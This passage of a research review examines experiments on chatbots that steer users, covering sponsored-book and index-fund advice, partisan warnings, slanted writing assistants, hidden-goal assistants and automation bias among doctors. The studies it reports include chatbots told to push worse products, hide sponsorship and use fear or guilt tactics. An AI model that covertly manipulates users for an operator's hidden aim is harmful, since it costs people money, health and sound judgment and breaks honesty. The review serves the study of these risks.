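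The stakes were also low. Nearly two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book with an average price of $7.40, so many of them cannot have cared much which book they had picked, and people with weak preferences are easy to persuade. The experiment does not show whether the same chatbots could sell people a book they would dislike, or an inferior version of another product, such as a washing machine.

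Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, users should have ignored the chatbot's extra enthusiasm for them. A user who did so would have chosen sponsored books about as often as people did with the neutral chatbot. Participants gave the enthusiasm far too much weight, even if the mistake did most of them little harm.

### When the promoted product is the worse one

In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, participants first decided how much of a 100-unit income to pay into an index fund in each of six periods. They then learned the fees and chose between Fund A and Fund B.

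A saver who pays in 80 units each time can compare the funds quickly by turning the fixed charge into a percentage. Fund A charges 2 units (2.5 percent of 80) plus 9 percent at the end, for a total of 11.5 percent. Fund B charges 6 units (7.5 percent) plus 3 percent at the end, for a total of 10.5 percent, so it is cheaper. Adding the percentages is slightly inexact because the final fee applies only to the money left after the fixed charge, but with these fees it always identifies the cheaper fund. The exact calculation, before any movement in the index, gives 78 × 0.91 = 70.98 units per payment for Fund A and 74 × 0.97 = 71.78 for Fund B.

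Of the savers, 300 chose without advice. Another 600 consulted a neutrally presented chatbot, 600 consulted one that their bank provided, and 600 consulted another participant who acted as a financial advisor. The chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini, a small, fast model. A random draw decided which fund each chatbot or human advisor promoted, and the human advisors earned £2.50 if the saver chose that fund. Another 200 savers consulted people who said they worked as financial advisors and received the same incentive.

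Without advice, 63.7 percent of savers chose the better fund. The table shows how advice changed this.

| Advisor | Savers who chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Savers who chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
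| Paid lay advisor | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Paid professional advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The last column shows how far the promotion moved people. Savers who used the bank's chatbot behaved as if 55 of every 100 took whichever fund it recommended, although the recommendation was drawn at random and so deserved no weight. Promotions of the better fund and of the worse fund roughly cancelled out. When the two are weighted equally, about 63 percent of the bank chatbot's users chose the better fund, almost the same share as among people who had no advice. A bank that always promoted the worse fund would have harmed its customers considerably.

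The chatbot could also lead people away from choices they tended to get right. Without advice, 88 percent of savers who paid in at least 67 units chose Fund B, which was better for them. Only 48 percent did when the neutral chatbot promoted Fund A. Greubel and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that financial literacy alone protects people from biased AI advice.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Even without advice, 72 percent of savers for whom Fund A was better chose Fund B. Many people in both groups seem to have chosen the fund with the lower percentage fee, a rule of thumb that the researchers mention. This rule identifies the better fund for large payments but not for small ones. A saver who picked Fund B for this reason had no calculation to compare with the chatbot's argument about fixed charges, so her change of mind is little evidence of how someone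 who had worked out both fees would respond.

Mistakes also cost savers very little. Allowing for average growth in the index, the saver with 80 units lost about 9 units by choosing Fund A, or roughly 2 pence at the experiment's exchange rate of 400 units to the pound. The expected loss was below 9 pence for any permitted payment, while everyone received £2.50 for taking part. Savers did not know how small the difference was, but they knew that a whole period's income was worth only 25 pence. Few people would check advice carefully for so little money, and someone choosing a pension might be more careful. However, fees like these are hard to compare whatever the stakes, and a person who cares more about the answer may rely more on advice.

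Participants knew that the chatbot had influenced them. On a five-point scale, they rated its influence on their choice at 3.4 on average, compared with 2.8 for lay advisors. They were a little less satisfied when it had promoted the worse fund. Satisfaction with the neutral chatbot averaged 3.75 in that case and 4.08 when it had promoted the better fund. The experiment measured how participants acted on the advice, but the researchers did not ask whether they had noticed any bias.

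### Whether people resist a paid human more

Lay advisors influenced savers much less than the bank's chatbot did, even though savers in both groups knew that another participant might gain from their decision. Greubel and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to be more suspicious of a human than of a chatbot, and the chatbot to argue better.

Every human advisor had a financial stake, and every saver who talked to one had read about it. Because no group consulted unpaid humans, the design cannot show how much, if any, of the human advisors' weaker influence came from distrust of their motives. Savers might have followed unpaid amateurs just as little.

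There is better evidence that the humans made weaker arguments. Professional advisors influenced savers more than lay advisors did, although savers knew about the professionals' incentive too. When professionals promoted the worse fund, 38.4 percent of savers still chose the better one, compared with 34.8 percent for the two chatbots combined. The difference was not statistically significant. These comparisons are rough because the professional group had only 200 savers.

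In the transcripts, AI advisors used the fees as an argument in 91 percent of conversations and human advisors in 81 percent. Human advisors argued from returns or performance in 59 conversations, and AI advisors did so in one. Those arguments were irrelevant because both funds followed the same index.

The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each advisor's messages from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the advisor was human. AI advice scored 6.2 on average and human advice 4.7. After they adjusted for these ratings, the chatbots' advantage in getting savers to take the promoted fund shrank from 12.2 points to 2.2. A gap of about 6 points remained when they also adjusted for features of the language, such as its emotional tone. GPT-5 mini had also written the AI advice and might rate its own style higher, but ratings by another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, led to similar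 results.

Human advisors could also recommend the better fund and give up the £2.50, whereas the chatbot was instructed never to abandon its assigned fund. In the earlier lottery experiment, nearly a quarter of advisors with an undisclosed incentive chose not to recommend the worse option. If some of the paid advisors here did the same, savers who followed their honest advice would appear to have resisted misleading advice.

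To isolate suspicion, researchers would have to keep the advice identical and vary both its supposed author and whether that author had a stake. Greubel and colleagues propose keeping the content fixed and changing the source, but not varying the stake. Until someone runs the full comparison, their experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can sell a worse product more effectively than an amateur can, but it doesn't show that people are less vigilant toward machines.

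### Labels and disclosures in chatbots

The book and fund experiments tested different kinds of disclosure. In the book experiment, labels identified the exact products the chatbot was promoting. Participants who saw the labels were about twice as good at detecting the bias as those who didn't, yet the share of sponsored choices fell only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent.

That difference was not statistically significant, but the labels may still have had some effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4 after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also ran the labelled condition about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, so differences between the samples could have hidden or exaggerated a small effect. Even a fall of 15 points would have left sponsored choices at 46 percent, compared with 27 percent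 with the neutral chatbot, which means the labels would have undone less than half of the persuasion.

One reason may be that the chatbots kept promoting the product despite the label. They used almost the same persuasion techniques with labels as without them. Occasionally they also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, which is how some blog readers had interpreted disclosures on their own. When a label appears beside a search result, there is no chatbot on the page persuading the customer to disregard it.

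Some participants may also have seen the label, liked the description and decided that they didn't mind, which is reasonable when the books are of similar quality. The labelled condition therefore shows that people can detect a promotion without discounting it, but not that everyone who failed to discount it was making a mistake.

The notice in the fund experiment contained much less information, since it gave neither the size of the bank's bonus nor the fund that would trigger it. It appeared in the general instructions, before savers had decided how much to invest, and the comprehension questions did not cover it. Some savers may have forgotten it by the time they opened the chat.

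A saver who remembered the notice could not have made much use of it, because it did not reveal the direction of the conflict of interest. As the two-card calculation showed, such a notice gives a rational listener a reason to discount the advice only if it lowers her opinion of the advisor. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of savers who avoided that fund was 0.8 percentage points higher with the notice than without it, with a margin of error of about 8 points. This is good evidence that a vague notice offers little protection. It is much weaker evidence about a specific disclosure placed next to the recommendation, such as "the bank earns more if you choose Fund A", because neither experiment combined a disclosure of that kind with a product that was clearly worse for the user.

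Earlier work had suggested that people overlook disclosures in chatbots. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. For some participants, the chatbot worked personalised product placements into its answers. Some of those participants also saw a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an advertisement. Clicking it opened a window that named the advertised products and explained why the user was seeing them.

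About half of the participants who had the link said afterwards that they had not noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. In the groups with advertising, between 67 and 88 percent noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant explained, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Without the link, advertising seemed to improve people's opinion of the chatbot. Participants rated the GPT-4o version with unlabelled advertisements the most credible and helpful, although an AI judge preferred answers without advertisements in every category of a standard test.

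Tang and colleagues' results are now dated, because their chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which later models have far surpassed. Each of the six groups also had only about 30 people, and the study measured opinions rather than purchases. Greubel and colleagues cite two other early experiments as evidence that conversational AI can shift consumers' preferences and spending: Werner and co-authors' *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) and Zac and Gal's *The Price of Advice* (2025). Chatbots have improved since both, so these experiments are a better guide to when researchers first saw the effect than to how large it is today.

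Tang and colleagues also observed that many more participants typed questions and requests about the advertisements into the chat than clicked on the link, a finding that depends less on the quality of the model. Participants asked the chatbot why it was showing them a product, or told it to stop. Asking is a natural way to investigate an advisor's motives, and people do the same with a salesman, but the chatbot's operator controls the answers. The bank's chatbot had a prepared reply for savers who asked about the bank's payment, and the chatbots in the persuasion and concealed conditions had instructions never to reveal that any book was sponsored. A user who asks and gets a reassuring answer may trust the recommendation more than if she had never wondered about it.

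Legal disclosure rules do not necessarily fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but Greubel and colleagues point out that this does not reveal whose interests the system serves. Some financial rules go further. US brokers who recommend securities to retail customers, for example, cannot meet their obligations through disclosure alone.

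The researchers propose a check that does not depend on the customer's vigilance. Under it, a firm should not recommend a product that never pays more than an otherwise equivalent one and sometimes pays less, unless the firm documents something about the client that reverses the ranking. They also suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could prompt an audit. Both ideas suit the index funds better than the books, because no book in the catalogue was worse than another for every reader, and shoppers were as happy with the persuading chatbot as with the neutral one.

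## Experiments with political or hidden agendas, and with warnings about them

Savers in the fund experiment barely reacted to a notice that did not name the fund their bank preferred. Politics is a better test of whether a warning can restore vigilance, because people are used to asking which side a source is on, and a one-sentence warning can name that side.

### Telling people that a chatbot favours the other party

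In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one common misconception about economics. On each of six topics, participants chose between a popular belief and the view of most academic economists, then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice. The popular beliefs included the claims that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant then discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

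Participants were randomly assigned what they saw before the conversation. A quarter saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".

The other two groups read that ChatGPT leaned toward the party they opposed. In the lighter version, Republicans learned that its training data contained a lot of material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, while Democrats learned that it contained a lot from cable news, X and conservative websites. The text said the chatbot might "inadvertently reflect" this outlook. The heavier version added true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats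 read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the heavier one, so the warnings reduced the chatbot's average effect by 23 and 28 percent. Both results differed significantly from the result with the general caution. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 34.4 percent of those who got no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who got the heavier warning.

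Because the chatbot was correcting mistakes, suspicion made participants less accurate, at least by the standard of mainstream economics. That standard works better for factual questions, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves, than for questions that are partly about values, such as whether a government should balance its budget like a household in difficulty.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also measured how people resisted. They had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the participant who was more argumentative or more dismissive, then combined about 60 comparisons per transcript into a score. People who had read the heavier warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. The researchers see this as motivated reasoning, in which people work harder to defend a belief when the challenge seems to come from political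 opponents. Suspicion of the chatbot's motives led participants to examine what it told them, but they put that effort into rebutting a correct argument.

The discounting appears to have been poorly calibrated. Republicans and Democrats read opposite descriptions of the same chatbot's politics before talking to it, and the effect of the warnings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Participants were reacting to the description, whether or not it was accurate.

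The warnings also reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception suited the participant's own party. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left. If it then argues against rent control, she should find the argument more credible because it goes against the chatbot's supposed leaning. If she instead believed that tax cuts pay for themselves, a left-wing slant could explain why the chatbot disagreed, and some discount would make sense. Participants seem to have trusted the chatbot less overall, without working out which arguments the slant could explain.

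None of the warnings mentioned that the chatbot made its argument because the researchers had instructed it to change participants' minds. Participants were warned instead about a political leaning that may have had nothing to do with the argument. A campaign could use this kind of warning against an accurate chatbot by calling it biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that politicians such as Trump, who has often called AI "woke", already make such accusations.

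### Noticing a slant without a warning

Participants in an earlier experiment received no warning, but the chatbots really were partisan. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss little-known political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Participants also played a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise their budgets after talking to the chatbot.

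People often moved toward the chatbot's politics even when those politics opposed their own. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot raised education's share by an average of 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

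When asked afterwards, 54 percent of the people who had used a partisan chatbot said it was likely or definitely biased. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many users of the neutral chatbot would have said the same, since someone guessing between yes and no would be right about half the time. Those who noticed the bias shifted about as much as those who did not. However, only about a hundred people in the comparison had noticed it, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a real difference. They also asked about bias at the end, so some participants may have recognised the slant only when the question prompted them to look back.

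Knowledge of AI offered slightly more protection. Among Democrats discussing topics that conservatives usually support, those who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced. The budget task gave only two weak hints of a similar effect. Participants rated their own knowledge, and people who consider themselves knowledgeable may differ in other ways, so these results only weakly support the researchers' suggestion that AI education could protect users.

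The chatbots' methods help explain why the slant was hard to spot. Fisher and colleagues had a GPT-4 model classify the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations and found no significant difference between the partisan chatbots and the neutral one. The chatbots differed in which aspects of the decision they emphasised. The conservative chatbot, for example, talked more about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices. To detect the slant, a user would have had to notice which considerations were missing, because watching for pressure or exaggeration would not have made the partisan chatbots seem more suspicious than the neutral one.

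The experiment used GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Its results are still evidence that people who notice a bias don't automatically correct for it, but they don't show how well people would detect a current model's slant.

### Writing assistants that lean one way

An assistant can also influence people without a conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and had hidden instructions to favour one side. In a later survey, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote without an assistant.

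Only 10 percent of participants who shared the assistant's opinion disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30 percent of those who held the opposite view. More people may have noticed the slant, since a person could find a suggestion one-sided but still reasonable. The gap between the groups suggests that people notice a slant mainly when it goes against them, which leaves them least protected when an assistant pushes them further in a direction they already favour.

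Sterling Williams-Ceci and her co-authors went on to test warnings. Dolan (2026) describes their two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured such tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who never accepted a suggestion. Another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

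In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions; "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the early warning to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

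One explanation is that people were no longer weighing the assistant's opinion. After writing in favour of a position, they may have changed their attitude to match what they wrote, or taken it as evidence of what they believed. The assistant may also have made one side's arguments easier to recall. In any of these cases, deciding to trust the assistant less would not undo the effect, because people would already see the opinion as their own. The researchers did not design the experiments to tell these explanations apart.

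A warning after the task also faces the difficulty that most participants denied the assistant had affected their thinking, so they would see nothing to correct. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would need to appear beside each suggestion as people write.

### Hidden goals in personal decisions

Operators could also give a hidden goal to an assistant that advises people on money, health or relationships. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options included products that exceeded the person's needs or would make them dependent. In emotional scenarios, such as personal conflicts, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

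Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. A neutral assistant tried to help them, a second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had both that goal and a set of psychological tactics for achieving it. Sabour and colleagues' abstract and results section give different figures for the financial decisions, so the table shows ranges.

| | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
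|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions: switched to a harmful option | 28–36% | 61–62% | 60% |
| Emotional decisions: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Financial decisions: participants who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| Emotional decisions: participants who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8% | 10% |

Psychological tactics did not lead more people to switch to harmful options. But in the financial decisions, more than twice as many participants became suspicious when the assistant used these tactics. The groups had about 40 people each, so these percentages are rough. They also understate suspicion, because the researchers never asked about ulterior motives and counted only participants who brought the subject up. Still, more than three quarters of the people who used an assistant with a hidden goal described it as helpful.

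*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, run at Google DeepMind and Google with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to move participants toward one side of a public policy question, one of two investment funds, or one of two dietary supplements. The researchers told some versions of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave other versions the same kind of covert goal but no such instructions, and told them not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

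In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, and 8.8 percent did when it wasn't. The instructed and uninstructed versions changed people's views and commitments about equally often, except that the instructed version strengthened more people's existing preferences about investments and reversed more people's preferences about supplements. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success. The model may have used these appeals when a user was already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that they backfired.

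Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health. When it had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, it was less successful at strengthening preferences about supplements than the health cards, which were presented as focus group reviews. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made Gemini less engaging, and that the cards may have been unusually convincing. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two.

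The cards were slanted too, so the experiments show how much a conversation adds to one-sided information, not how much harm the slant causes. One investment fund offered stability and the other a chance of higher returns, so neither was a dominated option, and a participant who moved toward the riskier fund had not necessarily made a mistake.

Sabour's and Akbulut's experiments had no warnings, but they suggest that telling users the assistant's goal could help more than telling them to watch for flattery, urgency or fear. A user watching only for those signs would miss an assistant that pursues a hidden goal in an ordinary, helpful tone.

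### What an AI label leaves out

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on making sure people are told when AI is involved. The European Union's disclosure rule for chatbots, for example, took effect on 2 August 2026. An AI label shows that AI produced the text, but not who sponsored it or why. A charity, a political party and a bank could all put the same label on the same model, and a sponsor could use a human writer instead of a chatbot.

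Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested the effect of authorship labels alone. In 2024, they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels did not significantly change this effect, even though 92 percent of the people who saw one believed it. Older participants, however, found messages with the AI label less persuasive than those with the human label.

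Other tests have produced mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which revealing that AI had written advice made the source seem less competent but did not change people's opinion of the advice or their intention to use it. In another, people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that the label made readers doubt even headlines that were true or written by humans, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. Since such a label lowers belief in true and false headlines alike, it does not help readers tell them apart.

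*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared information about authorship with information about motive in one experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to support the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. All participants knew that they were talking to a chatbot or other contact from a campaign promoting the policy. One group was told nothing more, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including its position, its method and the order to conceal its aim.

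Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label, but by only 6.3 when people had also read the instructions. Of those who saw only the label, 97.8 percent remembered it, so it didn't fail because people overlooked it. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. But this can't be the whole reason such labels fail, because in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31 percent of participants without a label thought that AI had written the message, and adding the label still made no difference.

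People who had read the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt less warmly toward the chatbot. They did not become significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign's methods more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it, so they directed some of their suspicion at the organisation behind the chatbot.

The experiment shows that people discounted what the chatbot said when its motive was disclosed, but most of the policies had no agreed right answer, so it can't show whether 6.3 points was the right amount of movement. The chatbot's support for a policy deserved no weight, as with the randomly assigned fund recommendations, though its facts could have deserved some.

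### Which warnings reduced the AI's influence

The warnings differed in what they told people, when they arrived and what kind of influence they had to counter.

| What people learned | When they learned it | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | Before the chat | Fell by 23% |
| The same, with evidence of its maker's political ties | Before the chat | Fell by 28% |
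| The writing assistant is biased | Before or after writing | No reduction |
| The chatbot is an AI | Before and during the chat | No meaningful change |
| The campaign chatbot's position, method and orders to conceal its aim | Before the chat | Fell by about half |

Telling people which way an AI is biased seems to help. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than the general caution that AI may be biased, and the card in the British experiment also told people which position the chatbot would defend. But this information is not always enough. The sponsored labels in the book experiment identified the exact products and did little to change what people chose.

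The evidence is less clear on whether naming a motive helps. The lighter partisan warning described an unintended slant from training data, and it worked almost as well as the one that added Altman's donations and photographs. In the British experiment, the campaign's interest was not hidden, yet people without the card still moved by more than 12 points. Reading the card's instructions may have made that interest harder to ignore, or people may have reacted mainly to the order to hide it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the card as a whole, so they can't tell which part mattered.

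A warning can work even on people who do not dislike the supposed interest. DiGiuseppe and Robison always linked the chatbot to the party a participant opposed, so their experiment cannot show how people would respond if told it favoured their own side. But strong partisans and people who deeply distrusted the opposing party did not react significantly more than other participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise found no evidence that the effect of their card depended on whether people had supported the policy beforehand.

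Timing alone does not explain the results either, because an early warning worked in the conversations but failed with the writing assistant. The difference may be that a suspicious user can argue with a chatbot but not with an assistant that finishes her sentences. In both chat experiments, the most effective warnings led people to argue more. But the experiments also differed in their models, topics and wording, and nobody has yet tested the same warning in both settings.

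Some biases are hard to correct for even when a user knows about them. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) cites earlier work in which telling people that a system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but didn't reliably reduce its influence. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user whatever her view, so she has to give little weight to its agreement, which is also the part of its advice she is most likely to find convincing.

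Warnings about an AI's competence are simpler to act on than warnings about its agenda. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples by their proportion of dark or light cells, first with an AI's recommendations and then alone. A warning that the AI could make mistakes made people less likely to absorb its bias. They could check each recommendation against the cells without knowing why it might be wrong. People who ask a chatbot about fracking or a pension usually have no such evidence in front of them, so they depend more on the warning being accurate.

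The published chat experiments have not tested that dependence. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave people warnings that had little to do with the chatbot's actual aim, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted the chatbot's real instructions. People became more suspicious in both cases. To measure calibration, researchers would need to give true and false warnings about chatbots whose advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and see whether people can tell which warnings to believe.

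## Automation bias and interface designs that make users check

A saver choosing between two funds may suspect that her bank's chatbot favours one and still buy it, because she can't tell from suspicion alone which costs less. She can find out only by comparing the fees, and people often skip such checks when the advice comes from a machine. If she skips this one, she will probably buy the fund the chatbot recommends.

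Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, for example by buying Fund A because the chatbot recommends it. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine missed it or left it out. For example, a saver might overlook the fee on the final value because the chatbot never mentioned it, even if everything the chatbot said was true.

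Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where crashes continued despite autopilots, partly because crews became complacent. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Skitka and her colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or think hard about the evidence they have. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributed the problem to how people divide their attention. People with several things to monitor give less attention to those a machine is already monitoring. This is sensible as long as the machine is reliable and nobody gains from its mistakes.

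### Doctors who received wrong advice

Training in AI does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations, and the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

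| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the flawed advice lowered the reasoning score by an average of 14 percentage points across all six cases, and the share of correct diagnoses by 18. If only the three flawed recommendations did harm, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. Every physician had access to AI advice, so the results can't show whether the flawed version left them worse off than no advice.

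Experience gives some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. An operator could build trust the same way, by giving good advice on questions where it has nothing to gain.

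Clinicians do not act on all the advice a language model gives them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examines 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya that used a language model in 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of the encounters. But the model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some might have appeared there without the model, but the clinicians seem to have had trouble telling which advice to ignore.

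### Misjudging competence and misjudging motive

These doctors had no reason to think that the advice served someone else's interest. Their competence vigilance and content checking failed. In the fund experiment, by contrast, the chatbot was competent but had instructions to promote a particular fund. Someone who looked only at the choices would see a person following a bad recommendation in both cases.

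The difference matters because users can more easily learn about an incompetent advisor's mistakes. Those mistakes occur on many kinds of questions, including ones where the user can see the right answer, so a few tests or a published track record will reveal them. Steering occurs only where the operator gains. A saver who tests the bank's chatbot on a tax calculation will learn that it is good at arithmetic, but not how it chooses funds. An overall success rate may not reveal the slant either, as in the two-card example.

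Content checking helps users catch both mistaken and deliberately biased advice. A saver who calculates the fees will reject Fund A whether the chatbot recommended it by mistake or on instructions. But checking takes effort, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Unlike an advisor that is simply mistaken, a seller has some control over how hard the advice is to check, because it can design a complicated fee schedule as well as the chatbot that explains it.

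### When people do check the content

People do notice some bad reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, a University of Kent study, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked British participants about everyday moral dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his uncle his old laptop for $200 and then learns that he could get $300 online. Participants gave their opinion, asked an AI system for advice on other problems, saw its recommendation on the dilemma, and then answered again.

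In the study's third experiment, with 663 participants, the AI always recommended the selfish option. One group also read good reasons for it, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the situation. A third read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

The recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than the one with none. Across these two groups, opinions moved an average of 8 points toward the selfish option on a 100-point scale. The recommendation with absurd reasons moved opinions about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation that "seems good enough" unless something in it looks obviously wrong.

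An earlier experiment in the same study separated this check from people's opinion of the advisor. Half of the 490 participants first used a version of the AI that gave useless advice. For example, it told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version about 71 points out of 100 lower than the good one. But when both versions then gave the same plausible advice about the dilemma, they were equally persuasive. Participants noticed that the advisor was incompetent but did not discount its next recommendation, much as shoppers in the book experiment saw the sponsored labels and still chose the promoted books.

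This kind of check would seldom stop a sponsor's chatbot, because the sponsor has no reason to make it mention sentient laptops. The study may also understate the effect of good reasons. Most people can work out why an extra $100 is welcome, so the AI's reasons may have told them little new. The researchers had not predicted the backfire effect, and they advise caution about it.

Some people may check more carefully than others. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) studied intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge is limited and may be wrong. They asked 99 students at a Polish university how humble they were about their health knowledge. Each student then read one of three conversations in which an AI assistant gave advice about exercise and mental health. One conversation was accurate,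 one claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can replace psychotherapy for clinical depression, and one claimed that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign the brain's pathways.

On a seven-point scale, students rated the credibility of the accurate conversation at 5.3, the milder pseudoscience at 3.7 and the stronger pseudoscience at 3.4. Humbler students gave lower ratings to the pseudoscience (the correlation was −.39 for the milder version and −.46 for the stronger one) but not to the accurate advice (−.04). This looks like calibration, since a general distrust of AI health advice would have lowered all three ratings. Students who thought an AI was involved in the conversation found it about as credible as those who thought two humans had written it.

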